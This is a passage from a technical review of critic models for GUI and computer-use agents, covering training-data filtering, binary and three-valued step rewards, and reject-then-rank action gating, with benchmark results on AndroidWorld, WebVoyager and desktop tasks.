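Wu and colleagues tested OS-Oracle in this role. They used two agents to produce 10,000 steps on phone tasks, then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on either all the steps or only those the critic accepted. On AndroidWorld, the model completed 12 of 116 tasks (10.34 percent) before this training, 14 (12.07 percent) after training on all the steps, and 18 (15.52 percent) after training on the filtered steps. They made two passes over the filtered data and one over the full data to even out the amount of training. The four-task advantage from filtering is encouraging but weak evidence.

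*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) uses two binary critics to keep an agent from learning wrong actions in its training runs. One judges whether an action is a reasonable plan, and the other judges whether the agent carried it out correctly. In a sample of 200 steps, the first agreed with human experts about 89 percent of the time and the second about 91 percent.

### Yes-or-no rewards

Critics can also supply rewards for training an agent. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a binary reward for each step. The agent first attempts tasks on live websites, and the system saves the screens it reaches. For each saved screen, the agent proposes several actions, and a critic marks each one correct or incorrect without executing it. The agent then learns from these marks through GRPO.

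He et al. argue that training on a critic's judgments tolerates its errors better than best-of-N does. One wrong preference in best-of-N decides what the device executes, whereas each judgment in training is one of thousands. Suppose a critic accepts 80 percent of right actions and 40 percent of wrong ones, and its errors are random. Right actions then receive twice as much reward on average, so training still favors them.

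However, averaging removes only random errors. If the critic always accepts clicks on the cart icon, the agent will learn to click it and will continue after training, when the critic is no longer used.

He and colleagues trained agents with a lenient critic, whose average reward was above 0.7, and a strict one, whose average was about 0.5. The agents completed 36.6 and 36.8 percent of tasks, respectively, on the web benchmark WebVoyager. The critic's strictness hardly mattered, as expected when training compares each reward with the group's average. This result doesn't show that the method tolerates wrong preferences, and the experiment didn't test best-of-N with the same critics.

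The next table shows task success for the 4-billion-parameter agent. The rule-based reward compares each action with the one from a successful run.

| Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Imitation of successful runs | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| Rule-based step reward | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| Critic's binary reward | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

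The critic's reward did best on two of the three benchmarks. Its main advantage is probably that it works on any screen, including those from failed runs, where the rule-based reward has no reference action. When He et al. restricted both rewards to screens from successful runs, the critic's lead on WebVoyager shrank from almost 8 points to 2.

A binary reward gives every accepted action the same credit. If the critic accepts both "Buy Now" and "Add to Cart", the agent gets no extra reward for choosing "Buy Now", the shorter route. He et al. address this by instructing the critic to mark an action incorrect if a strictly better one exists. This separates optimal from suboptimal actions, but "Add to Cart" then gets no more credit than "Back".

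One stage of Xiaomi-GUI-0's training uses a reward with three values. Checks run in order of increasing computation and stop at the first failure. A response that the program can't parse or execute gets −1.0. A response gets −0.5 if its action is wrong, its reasoning lacks a required part, or a language model flags the reasoning as conflicting with the screen or the action. A response that passes every check gets 1.0. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* rejects a weighted sum of separate scores because the scores are hard to put on a common scale and training is sensitive to the weights.

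The third value doesn't measure how good an action is, since "Add to Cart" and "Back" would both get −0.5 if the reference action were "Buy Now". Training also subtracts each group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group with no malformed responses, −0.5 and 1.0 have the same effect as 0 and 1.

The finished agent completed 72.0 percent of tasks on RealMobile and 78.9 percent on AndroidWorld, where the best earlier model in the comparison completed 77.6 percent. Training also included two other stages and a large amount of new data, so these results don't show how much the reward contributed.

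Neither project compares its reward with a finer-grained one. The closest evidence comes from Wan and colleagues and from Shang and colleagues. Their graded step rewards brought gains of 3 to 4 points, which are small enough to be due to chance.

### Reject first, then rank

GAIA combines accepting and ranking by ranking only the actions it accepts. If both decisions use the same score, rejecting first doesn't change the result, because the highest-scoring candidate passes the threshold whenever any candidate does. A separate rejection step helps only if it uses different information. For example, that step could block purchases and deletions the user didn't ask for, and a graded critic could then rank the remaining actions by how directly they advance the task.

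The gate also has to be stricter when there are more candidates. Suppose it accepts 10 percent of wrong actions, and its errors are independent. If there are eight candidates and all are wrong, the chance that it accepts at least one is $1-0.9^8$, or about 57 percent. To keep this chance at 10 percent, the gate could accept only about 1.3 percent of wrong actions.

*LiteGUI* (2026) uses yes-or-no judgments both to screen actions and to rank those that fail. A model judges each action three times, and the system executes it if at least two of the verdicts are "Yes". Otherwise the agent revises the action, up to three times. If no version passes, the system executes the one with the most "Yes" votes, or the latest of these if there is a tie. The number of votes serves as a coarse graded score. This fallback keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the system may still execute a dangerous action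 that the model rejected.

Nguyen and colleagues have a judge mark each of three candidates as feasible or rejected and then rank them. Both the agent and the judge can read a tutorial for the task. The table shows success on the 360 desktop tasks with up to 50 steps, including results for a judge without tutorials.

| Agent | No tutorial, alone | No tutorial, with judge | Tutorial, alone | Tutorial, with judge |
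|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 32.5% | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 65.1% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

The judge added 1 to 6 points with tutorials, but without them it helped only one of the three agents. These results measure the combined effect of rejecting and ranking, so they don't show what the rejection step adds by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the judge real screenshots of where each candidate would lead. With tutorials, this changed the success rates in the table by less than 4 points in either direction. In many of the remaining failures, the judge didn't detect that the task was already complete, so it had no basis for rejecting further actions.
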